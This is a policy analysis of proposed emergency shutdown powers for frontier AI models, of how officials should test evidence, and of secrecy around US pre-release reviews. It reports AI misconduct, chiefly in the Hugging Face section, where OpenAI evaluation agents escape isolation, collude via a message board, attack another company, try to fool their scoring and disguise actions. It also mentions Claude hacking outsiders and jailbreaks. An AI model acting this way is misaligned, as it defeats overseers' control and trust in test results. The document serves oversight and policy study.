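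Anthropic's main defense was that public models such as GPT-5.5 could do the same things. The U.S. House bill only partly supports that defense. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available," and Anthropic could argue that anyone could already get such help from GPT-5.5. But the bill also excludes information available from a source "other than a foundation model," which suggests that other AI models do not count as public sources. If the government won on that reading, every developer could lose the argument that its model added nothing new, even if they all sold the same ability. Congress should choose between these readings before anyone has to litigate them in an emergency.

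Lutnick could probably have issued a provisional order, because a preliminary determination based on Amazon's report and the NSA's check might have been enough. He would have had to state the order's basis and the conditions for lifting it, and his letter gave neither. A final order would have been much harder to defend on the evidence now public.

He might also have avoided Section 8, which is the exclusive authority only for orders that rest in substantial part on imminent catastrophic risk. Kessler later said the June order was based on the risks of disseminating the model, and some officials pointed to suspected Chinese access. A future Secretary could describe an order as an ordinary export control and so avoid the written finding, the hearing and the expiry date. Congress could prevent this by applying Section 8 to any order that takes a frontier model away from the general public on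 security grounds, without changing controls on sales to particular foreign buyers.

The bill's deadlines are its clearest weakness. Anthropic restored access 19 days after the order, but a provisional order under the bill would not have expired until July 27. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the day of the order, Commerce could have waited until July 12 to decide, 11 days after Fable was available again. Shortening the provisional period from 45 days to 30 would have made no difference, but shortening the hearing deadline from 30 days to seven would have produced a ruling while both models were still restricted.

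The 14-day deadline for answering requests to lift an order would have required an answer by June 26, but such a request is a poor substitute for the hearing. The developer has a right to see the evidence only at the hearing, so someone asking for an order to be lifted has to argue against reasons they may not know.

Ordinary civil procedure is much faster. When a federal court issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days, and the other side can ask the court to dissolve it on two days' notice. Reviewing an order in an AI emergency may take longer, since testers have to reproduce a result and the few engineers who could help may be busy fixing the flaw. But a short first hearing could be limited to whether the evidence justifies keeping the order until a fuller hearing. Without that first hearing, a Secretary could impose an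 order, extract commitments from the developer and lift the order before anyone had examined its basis.

### Four other approaches

Lawmakers elsewhere have also begun to write shutdown powers, and most of the proposals date from the same month.

| Source | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act outline (US House, November 19) | Emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" | Discussion draft published December 2; no vote |
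| California's recommendations (November 18) | Authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Not enacted; the governor-elect plans to work on them with the legislature from January |
| *Guardrails for growth* (UK House of Commons, November) | A "power to stop" | A parliamentary report, which cannot create a legal power by itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Law; under the Act's timetable, enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026 |

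Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, and Beyer says they are still seeking comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the discussion draft two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main federal proposals, partly because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would give the Secretary of Commerce evidence that did not come from the developer or its competitors. But the emergency power would take effect almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months, so for more than a year the Secretary might be able to halt a model before the safety standards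 and evaluators were in place.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported on the California recommendations, which Governor Gavin Newsom released shortly before leaving office. Bureau of AI notes that they combine the shutdown power with containment plans that developers would have to prepare and have verified. The plans matter because an order accomplishes little if nobody has worked out how to switch the model off or what else would stop working. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a state order could affect users everywhere. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act might not have blocked such an order, because it overrides state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and makes Section 8 exclusive only among federal officials.

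Only the European power is already law. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. A request for a restriction or withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate." Although these are called requests, a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before a decision, but the Commission can skip this in urgent cases.

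Article 93 suits a regulator that expects to negotiate with a company over weeks. It sets no expiry date or timetable for review. Its power to restrict or withdraw models applies to those on the European market, so it largely excludes training and internal use. The FRONTIER Act sets a higher threshold for using its powers, but those powers apply more widely.

### Precise and broad triggers

Bureau of AI objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" identifies the evidence that would justify an order. Officials would have to work that out under pressure. The criticism is fair, though the phrases come from an outline and a set of recommendations, which are not yet statutes. It also applies partly to the FRONTIER Act, which defines the harm precisely in deaths and dollars but would still require officials to judge what a test result implies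 about a disaster that has not happened.

A precise trigger can miss a danger that its drafters did not foresee. In July, OpenAI's agents evaded their developer's control and attacked another company, which fits the FRONTIER Act's description of dangerous conduct. But the attack did not kill anyone or destroy $1 billion in property, so officials would have had to show that the same model could soon do something far worse. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the incident led Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to push in August for new language on containing models.

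The single-incident requirement creates a similar gap. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand separate thefts of $5 million each, they would steal $5 billion without any one incident coming close to the threshold. The definition also doesn't cover a model that is rapidly improving its successors but has not yet harmed anyone. California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act draft both address that case through separate powers to limit how fast AI systems improve, which may be better than broadening an emergency power to cover it.

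Broad triggers cover these cases but make abuse easier. An official who dislikes a company can usually find something about its model to call a serious danger. The court ruling against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows this concern is realistic. A broad trigger also makes honest mistakes harder to correct, because without a fixed test a reviewer cannot easily conclude that officials failed to meet it.

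Legislators could set different triggers for different orders. They could list observable events, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or copying its own weights, that would justify a suspension of a few days without proof of likely casualties. A general clause could cover unlisted dangers, with a quicker hearing and an earlier expiry date. Longer suspensions would need evidence of severe harm. Some shutdowns would still be mistaken, since a harmless software error can look like an escape, but they would be short.

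### Objections to any shutdown power

Civil-liberties advocates have faced a similar question over Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the US President emergency powers over communications networks. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Eshoo, describes a proposal to limit those powers. The President could act only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security. The action would have to be narrowly tailored and use the least restrictive means, and congressional leaders would have to be told within 12 hours. People also use AI models to find information and to write, so taking one offline can interfere with speech even when officials are worried only about hacking.

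Section 8 falls short of that standard. It permits narrow orders without requiring them, and it gives the Secretary three days to notify Congress. The duty to lift unnecessary restrictions helps only after users have lost access, though Section 8's defenders could argue that it has much the same effect as a rule of least restrictive means. Officials could be required to explain in writing why a narrower order would not work, which would take little time and could prevent some of that loss of access.

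Retaliation is a harder problem. Before there is a final order, the bill lets courts hear a claim that Section 8 itself is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly let them hear a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a particular company for its views. On a strict reading, a developer with good evidence of retaliation might have to stay offline until the Secretary issued a final order. Congress could fix this by extending the exception to constitutional challenges to individual orders.

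One objection is that the power would hurt innovation, because investors and customers will avoid a product that an official can withdraw overnight. The loss may also fall on a developer that did nothing wrong, and Section 8 provides no compensation for a mistaken order. Obernolte answers that developers would get "clear rules of the road," and his colleague Scott Franklin stresses that the bill focuses on a handful of companies. They have a point, because the events of June showed that developers can be shut down even without a dedicated law. Under Section 8, a company would at least know what officials had to find and when the order would expire.

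Opponents may prefer voluntary commitments. The June executive order relied on them, and Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, notes that it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and that AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Voluntary action can be quicker than any order and avoids a legal fight. But it works only while the developer agrees that there is a danger, and Anthropic did not agree that there was one in June.

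Some supporters of regulation think an emergency power is not enough. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Licensing might catch some dangers earlier, but it would give officials influence over every release, including the many that prove harmless. An emergency power intrudes less on ordinary business, so it depends heavily on how well officials can judge the evidence when they receive a warning.

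## Testing the evidence for an emergency order

Officials usually hear about a dangerous model from someone with a stake in how the government responds. The June warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic but also develops its own AI models. Such a warning can still be right, and officials may have no other evidence. They need to know what each kind of source tends to miss or exaggerate, and to have checks that work even if the source is wrong.

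### Who supplies the evidence

| Source | What it can show | Typical bias or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, training records and internal test results | Has the most to lose from an order |
| Government testers | Results under conditions that officials control | May work for the department that issues the order; need the developer's cooperation |
| Outside evaluators | A specialist second opinion | Often see only what the developer selects, and may want it to invite them back |
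| Rivals | Skilled testing of a released model | Gain customers if the model goes offline |
| Victims | What happened in their own systems | Cannot see the model's reasoning or training |
| Whistleblowers | Facts that managers have not disclosed | May know only part of the story, and risk their jobs |

A developer can mislead officials without lying if it doesn't know about a problem. According to a security blog's reading of Anthropic's risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), the company disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards that it had missed for eleven months. Developers also choose how to describe the problems they do know about. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that Anthropic told Congress the best explanation for incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders was a misconfiguration, not the model's goals.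 Anthropic later retreated from that explanation, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

Government testers have no company to protect, but they lack agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out in its June comments on a proposed federal framework that specialists have not settled how to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with weapons. The framework would have left CAISI to develop those methods later with the companies it was evaluating.

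Whistleblowers could correct some of these biases if the law protected them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found such protection in most of the frontier AI frameworks it compared. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act has none. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. However, the Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but not those from the public, so an employee might risk their job to send a warning that goes unread.

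### Incident reports

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way to generate evidence. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and state bodies check their claims. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

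The FRONTIER Act would cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours and keep a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. It would also cover more incidents. California counts a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury, while the federal bill would count either one even without harm. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, this would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. That seems right, but the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could let the deadline pass while disputing whether a breakout qualifies. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

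The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that monitors its models poorly may never trigger the deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives bill also requires the report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. That would be enough to start an inquiry but far too little to support an emergency order. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation.

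The public would see almost none of this. SB 53, as published on CounselStack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law, though state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get anonymized summaries once a year, starting in 2028. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes a competing bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. His bill would give developers seven days to report an incident, but the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Congress could combine the FRONTIER Act's shorter reporting deadline with the Moran bill's notice to congressional leaders. Members might then be able to question an order while it was still in force.

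### Five checks

If officials have to issue an order before they finish these checks, they should continue them while the model is offline.

Officials should begin by having someone other than the original finder repeat the test on the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on, and count how often the result recurs. A jailbreak that succeeds once in 500 attempts is much less alarming than one that succeeds every time. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an independent verification organization to reproduce a finding at any time, but only at the very largest developers.

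Testers should then give the same task to models that are already available, including those whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic made this comparison in June, but it ran the tests itself, so officials should run their own. They should measure whether each model succeeds and how much time and expertise it saves. If an expert needs a week with an older model to do what a beginner can do in an hour with the new one, the new one adds a good deal of risk.

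Officials should next estimate the added harm. A test measures an ability, but harm also depends on who can use that ability and what defenses exist. For a software flaw, officials would need to estimate how many systems have it and how soon their owners could repair them. They should also estimate the harm the shutdown would do. These estimates will often span a wide range, and the decision-maker should see the full range.

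Officials should also record doubts and dissent, which Section 8 does not require. A Secretary could overrule an Under Secretary who thought the evidence was weak without mentioning the disagreement in the written finding. A short note of who disagreed and why would take minutes to write, and a court could later use it to see whether officials had ignored a serious objection.

Finally, officials should state what would lead them to reverse the decision. The bill already requires an order to give the conditions for lifting it, but a Secretary could write conditions that only a repair would meet. Officials should also say what evidence would show that they had been wrong, such as repeated failures to reproduce a jailbreak. Otherwise, a developer might have to fix a nonexistent problem to get the order lifted.

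### What a second test adds: an illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tip about a dangerous model is 30% likely to be right, and officials have a test that detects a real problem 90% of the time but raises a false alarm 20% of the time when there is none.

Out of 1,000 such tips, 300 would be right and 700 wrong. The test would flag 270 of the right tips and 140 of the wrong ones, so about 66% of the 410 flagged tips would be right. A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag 243 of the 270 and 28 of the 140, so about 90% of the tips that both tests flagged would be right. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a tip is right by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The odds start at 3 to 7, rise to about 1.9 to 1 after the first test, and reach about 8.7 to 1 after the second.

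| Evidence | Chance that the problem is real |
|---|---|
| Tip alone | 30% |
| One positive test | 66% |
| Two positive tests, fully independent | 90% |
| Two positive tests, partly sharing a flaw | 78% |
| Two positive tests, the second always matching the first | 66% |
| One positive and one negative test, fully independent | 19% |

Two tests can share a flaw. For example, both may rely on the same automated grader, which mistakes a confident but useless answer for a working attack. If the second test repeats half of the first test's 140 false alarms, it flags 70 of those harmless cases instead of 28, and only 78% of the cases that both tests flag are real. If the second test always matches the first, it adds no information. In June, the NSA confirmed Amazon's finding. If the agency only repeated Amazon's steps, it could have caught a mistake in carrying out the test, but not a mistake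 in judging what the result meant.

The starting estimate matters too. If officials had given the tip only a 10% chance, perhaps because it came from a rival with a record of exaggerating, one positive test would have raised that to 33% and two independent ones to 69%.

How sure officials need to be depends on the stakes. If they are 30% sure that a model is dangerous, suspending it is worthwhile when the harm prevented would be more than about 2.3 times the harm of suspending a safe model. If they are 66% sure, the harm prevented only needs to be about half the harm of a mistaken suspension. The case for acting on a tip alone is therefore strong when the feared harm is catastrophic and the suspension is short. It is much weaker when public models already offer the same help, because suspending one model would prevent very little harm.

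### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face gave the first public account of the July 2026 attack on its systems, and its staff later reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from their logs. OpenAI's account followed days later and identified the attackers as agents from one of its cybersecurity evaluations. Neither account was enough on its own, because Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning and OpenAI was reporting on itself.

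On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let in outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke at length with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of a message board the agents had improvised. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

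The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the test answers, as early accounts had suggested. That is worse for a government, because officials deciding on an emergency order may have to rely on test scores.

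For the first two visits, the investigation team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied a much larger one, and the investigators substantially revised their report. To test how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and checked whether the set included the agent that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Officials in an emergency will often have to decide with limited evidence selected by the company, closer to the first 285 transcripts than to the larger set.

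The three investigators could not read all this material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attackers were copies of that model. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them. This could be a shared flaw like the one in the example, since a model that overlooks its own kind of misconduct may overlook it every time. The records were also imperfect because at least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

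OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its scope in advance. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Officials considering a shutdown would need this information most. The team also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but an emergency order should require the developer to keep a copy that authorized testers can run in isolation.

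An order should also require the developer to preserve its logs immediately. When OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents already had enough access to alter it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had made significant changes but could not rule them out.

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule might have given the government an earlier warning. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the message board on June 26. If the company had noticed then and regarded it as a loss of control, the rule would have required a report by June 29, well before the attack.

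A full investigation takes much longer. The August report appeared 44 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, so a provisional order issued on the day of the cutoff would have had one day left. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's view that a thorough inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. An emergency order would therefore probably need a quick inquiry to decide whether to keep the suspension and a longer one to find the cause.

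### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews the safety claims that companies make in advance. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI that automates research. The company's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend.

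Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its argument but not independently confirm the facts behind it. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their low-risk estimate depends mainly on the models' limited abilities, so it may no longer hold once a stronger model arrives.

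Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may have been good security reasons for leaving them out, but readers of the public version would have gotten too favorable an impression of the monitoring.

Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. One result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that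 this evidence had been redacted, so outsiders at least know how much of the evidence they cannot check. The October reviewers had been given much less access, but their text was not redacted.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed that the risk from automated research had been low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company attributed this to its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models.

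### What makes an evaluation independent

Evaluators first need enough access to check a developer's claims instead of just repeating them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and without enough access for a proper evaluation, so the work should not be called an audit. The FRONTIER Act would give independent verification organizations prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems at the largest developers. The organizations' reports would have to describe any significant limits on their access.

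Evaluators should also choose their own tests. At OpenAI's request, the team added one of its seven questions, on whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behavior. The question was fair, but its answer might shift some of the blame. Under the bill, verification organizations would propose their own methods, and the Under Secretary would approve them when licensing the organization. But the developer would still choose which organization to hire, and could presumably replace a strict one with a more lenient one.

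Funding creates similar pressure. METR does not accept payment from OpenAI for its assessments, and it says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. A government cannot count on other evaluators finding that kind of support. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules for verification organizations, and the Government Accountability Office to report each year on their independence from the industry. A simpler safeguard would be for the government to assign the evaluator in an emergency and pay for the work from a levy on all large developers.

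Conflict-of-interest rules also need to cover the jobs experts take later. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the California office that receives SB 53 reports. The same few experts may evaluate a company one year and work for it the next, though none of these moves suggests that the contributors' work was biased. A waiting period would reduce the conflict, but it would also shrink an already small pool of experts.

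The last condition is freedom to publish. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it let the team publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. A legal right of access would help with the investigators' worry because they would no longer depend on an invitation.

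Anthropic argues that some evidence should go to evaluators but not the public, because it could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's approval rests on judgment that outsiders cannot examine. Cotra thinks the field cannot develop safety standards that way. Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different material. A working jailbreak should stay secret until the developer has fixed it, but test methods, error rates and the reasons for a conclusion can usually be published much earlier. The bill would let officials challenge a redaction in a verification organization's report as too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to rule, which is longer than the June shutdown lasted.

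## Explaining the evidence to the public

Officials can tell the public much about an emergency order without explaining how to repeat a jailbreak. People who have lost access to a model mostly need to know what the government did, under what law, in response to what kind of danger, and when the restriction will end. Few of those facts would help an attacker. In June the Commerce Department published none of them with its order, and the White House has since kept secret its rules for reviewing new models before release.

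### What to publish, and when

A public notice can go out with the order. It should confirm that the order exists and state its legal basis, its scope, the kind of danger, how confident officials are in the evidence, how access can be restored, and when the order will be reviewed. It can describe the danger in a phrase such as "helps users write working cyberattacks." A hospital that relies on the model can use the scope and the review date to decide whether to look for another supplier. Hiding the order's existence would achieve little, since users notice when a model stops answering.

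Officials should withhold the details of the weakness until developers have fixed it. These include the jailbreak, transcripts of the tests, and any flaws the model found in other companies' software. Once the details are published, outside researchers can use them to check whether officials judged the weakness correctly.

A few things may have to stay secret for much longer, such as an informant's identity, an intelligence method, or instructions for a weapon. Officials can still disclose in the notice that they have withheld something and what kind of thing it is.

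Software security has worked in a similar way for decades. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a repair and up to 30 more for users to install it. Since July 2025 the team has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product it affects and when the deadline expires. The public learns about the problem and when to expect a full account, with very little revealed to attackers.

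Governments should copy the deadline in particular. A jailbreak may never have a complete fix, and a widely used cipher with a weakness can take years to replace, so a promise to publish "after the repair" could postpone publication indefinitely. A software researcher can publish over the company's objections, but the department that issues an emergency order controls both the evidence and the timing. The order, or the law behind it, therefore needs to set the publication date.

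Export-control law offers a precedent for publishing the trigger. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the rules have long included unclassified thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computing hardware, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Encryption controls generally start at symmetric keys longer than 56 bits, so an exporter can check a product's specification to see whether it exceeds the threshold.

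De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, proposes a public screen based on computing power or capability, with the detailed tests kept secret. Computing power is easy to measure, but no single number neatly captures a dangerous ability. Developers can change what a model can do through additional training that barely adds to the total computing power used. A list of abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, would reflect the danger more directly but be harder to apply.

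### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the Anthropic shutdown. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security would develop the tests, but the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified after consulting other officials.

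The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The general public could wait considerably longer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

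The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. When Trump signed it, the White House wrote in a post quoted by PBS, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that because participation is voluntary, coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors.

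The order classifies the testing process but not the framework. But a White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete and the administration would not publish it. The official explained that unclassified material was not something to "broadcast" to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

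Some of the contents leaked the next day. People briefed at the White House told reporters that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. It applies to models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that developers would have to limit their own employees' access during the review and keep detailed logs. Companies that officials had not invited to the briefing still did not know what the framework required.

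### The gated release of GPT-5.6

The government restricted access to a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, before finishing the framework. The limited rollout began on June 26 at officials' request and lasted two weeks by De Mooy's count. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government, stresses in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), that there was no public order for the restriction.

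A request gives the public even less to examine than an order does. Officials did not have to name a legal basis or an end date, and customers had no formal decision to challenge. A duty to publish a notice with each emergency order would not have covered this episode. A better rule would apply the duty whenever officials ask a developer to delay or narrow a general release on security grounds and the developer agrees.

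OpenAI may well have preferred the quieter route, which spared its customers the abrupt loss of service that Anthropic's customers suffered. But it is hard to know how freely OpenAI chose it. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that developers comply with such requests partly because their own models alarm them and partly because they fear what the government would do if they refused. The June shutdown gave them good reason for that fear.

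### What the government has released since August

Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported a week later that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had urged the White House to publish the framework.

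The lawsuit first produced 132 pages from the White House science office. Marcus (2026) posted images of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, and nearly everything except a few officials' names was blacked out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

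Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known website, gives the most detailed description of that refusal. It summarizes the government's letter of October 30. Officials had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. One was the seven-page framework itself, dated July 31. Another was a draft executive order that discussed legal authority. The other 28 were messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated June 25, the day before the limited release of GPT-5.6, so some may concern that model.

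The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information. This seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. The letter came with an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents, so the public at least knows the framework's title, date and length. Those details seem unlikely to help an attacker.

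The government's own model testers are also telling the public less. In June, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let the center publish its research where possible. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research."

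According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center, now renamed, still has the job of leading unclassified evaluations. NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the second of which came out only in August. It also includes a guide to preparing for incidents and a draft on evaluation methods that is open for comment until February 22, 2027. But the summaries of the center's recent assessments do not name any new American models, the ones a US emergency order would most likely restrict.

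CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what the government can safely publish. CAISI gave scores with margins of error, described its methods, and kept some test questions private. It also indicated how confident it was, writing that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out.

For comparison, the testers included American models with some safeguards switched off. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. These figures cannot settle the June dispute, because the order covered later models and the argument was about a jailbreak. But similar figures for Fable 5 would have helped outsiders judge Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do as much. The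 government published some scores of this kind that summer, so it can hardly argue that they are too dangerous to publish.

### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and proposes judging the government's reviews by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about them.

| Question | What Executive Order 14409 provides | What the public still lacks |
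|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold, as determined by the NSA director | The kinds of ability that count and the standard of evidence |
| How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners | When the clock starts, grounds for an extension, and what follows if officials have not decided |
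| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | Developers and officials choose trusted partners together | The criteria and the names |
| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | No appeal; the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court | Any written reasons or route to another decision-maker |
| What will the public be told, and when? | No duty to tell the public anything | The number of reviews, their length and their outcomes |

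The order partly addresses the first three questions and does not address the last two. After the June shutdown, a developer that left a review could reasonably fear the same treatment. This weakens the argument the administration could make that a voluntary program needs no appeal because developers can leave.

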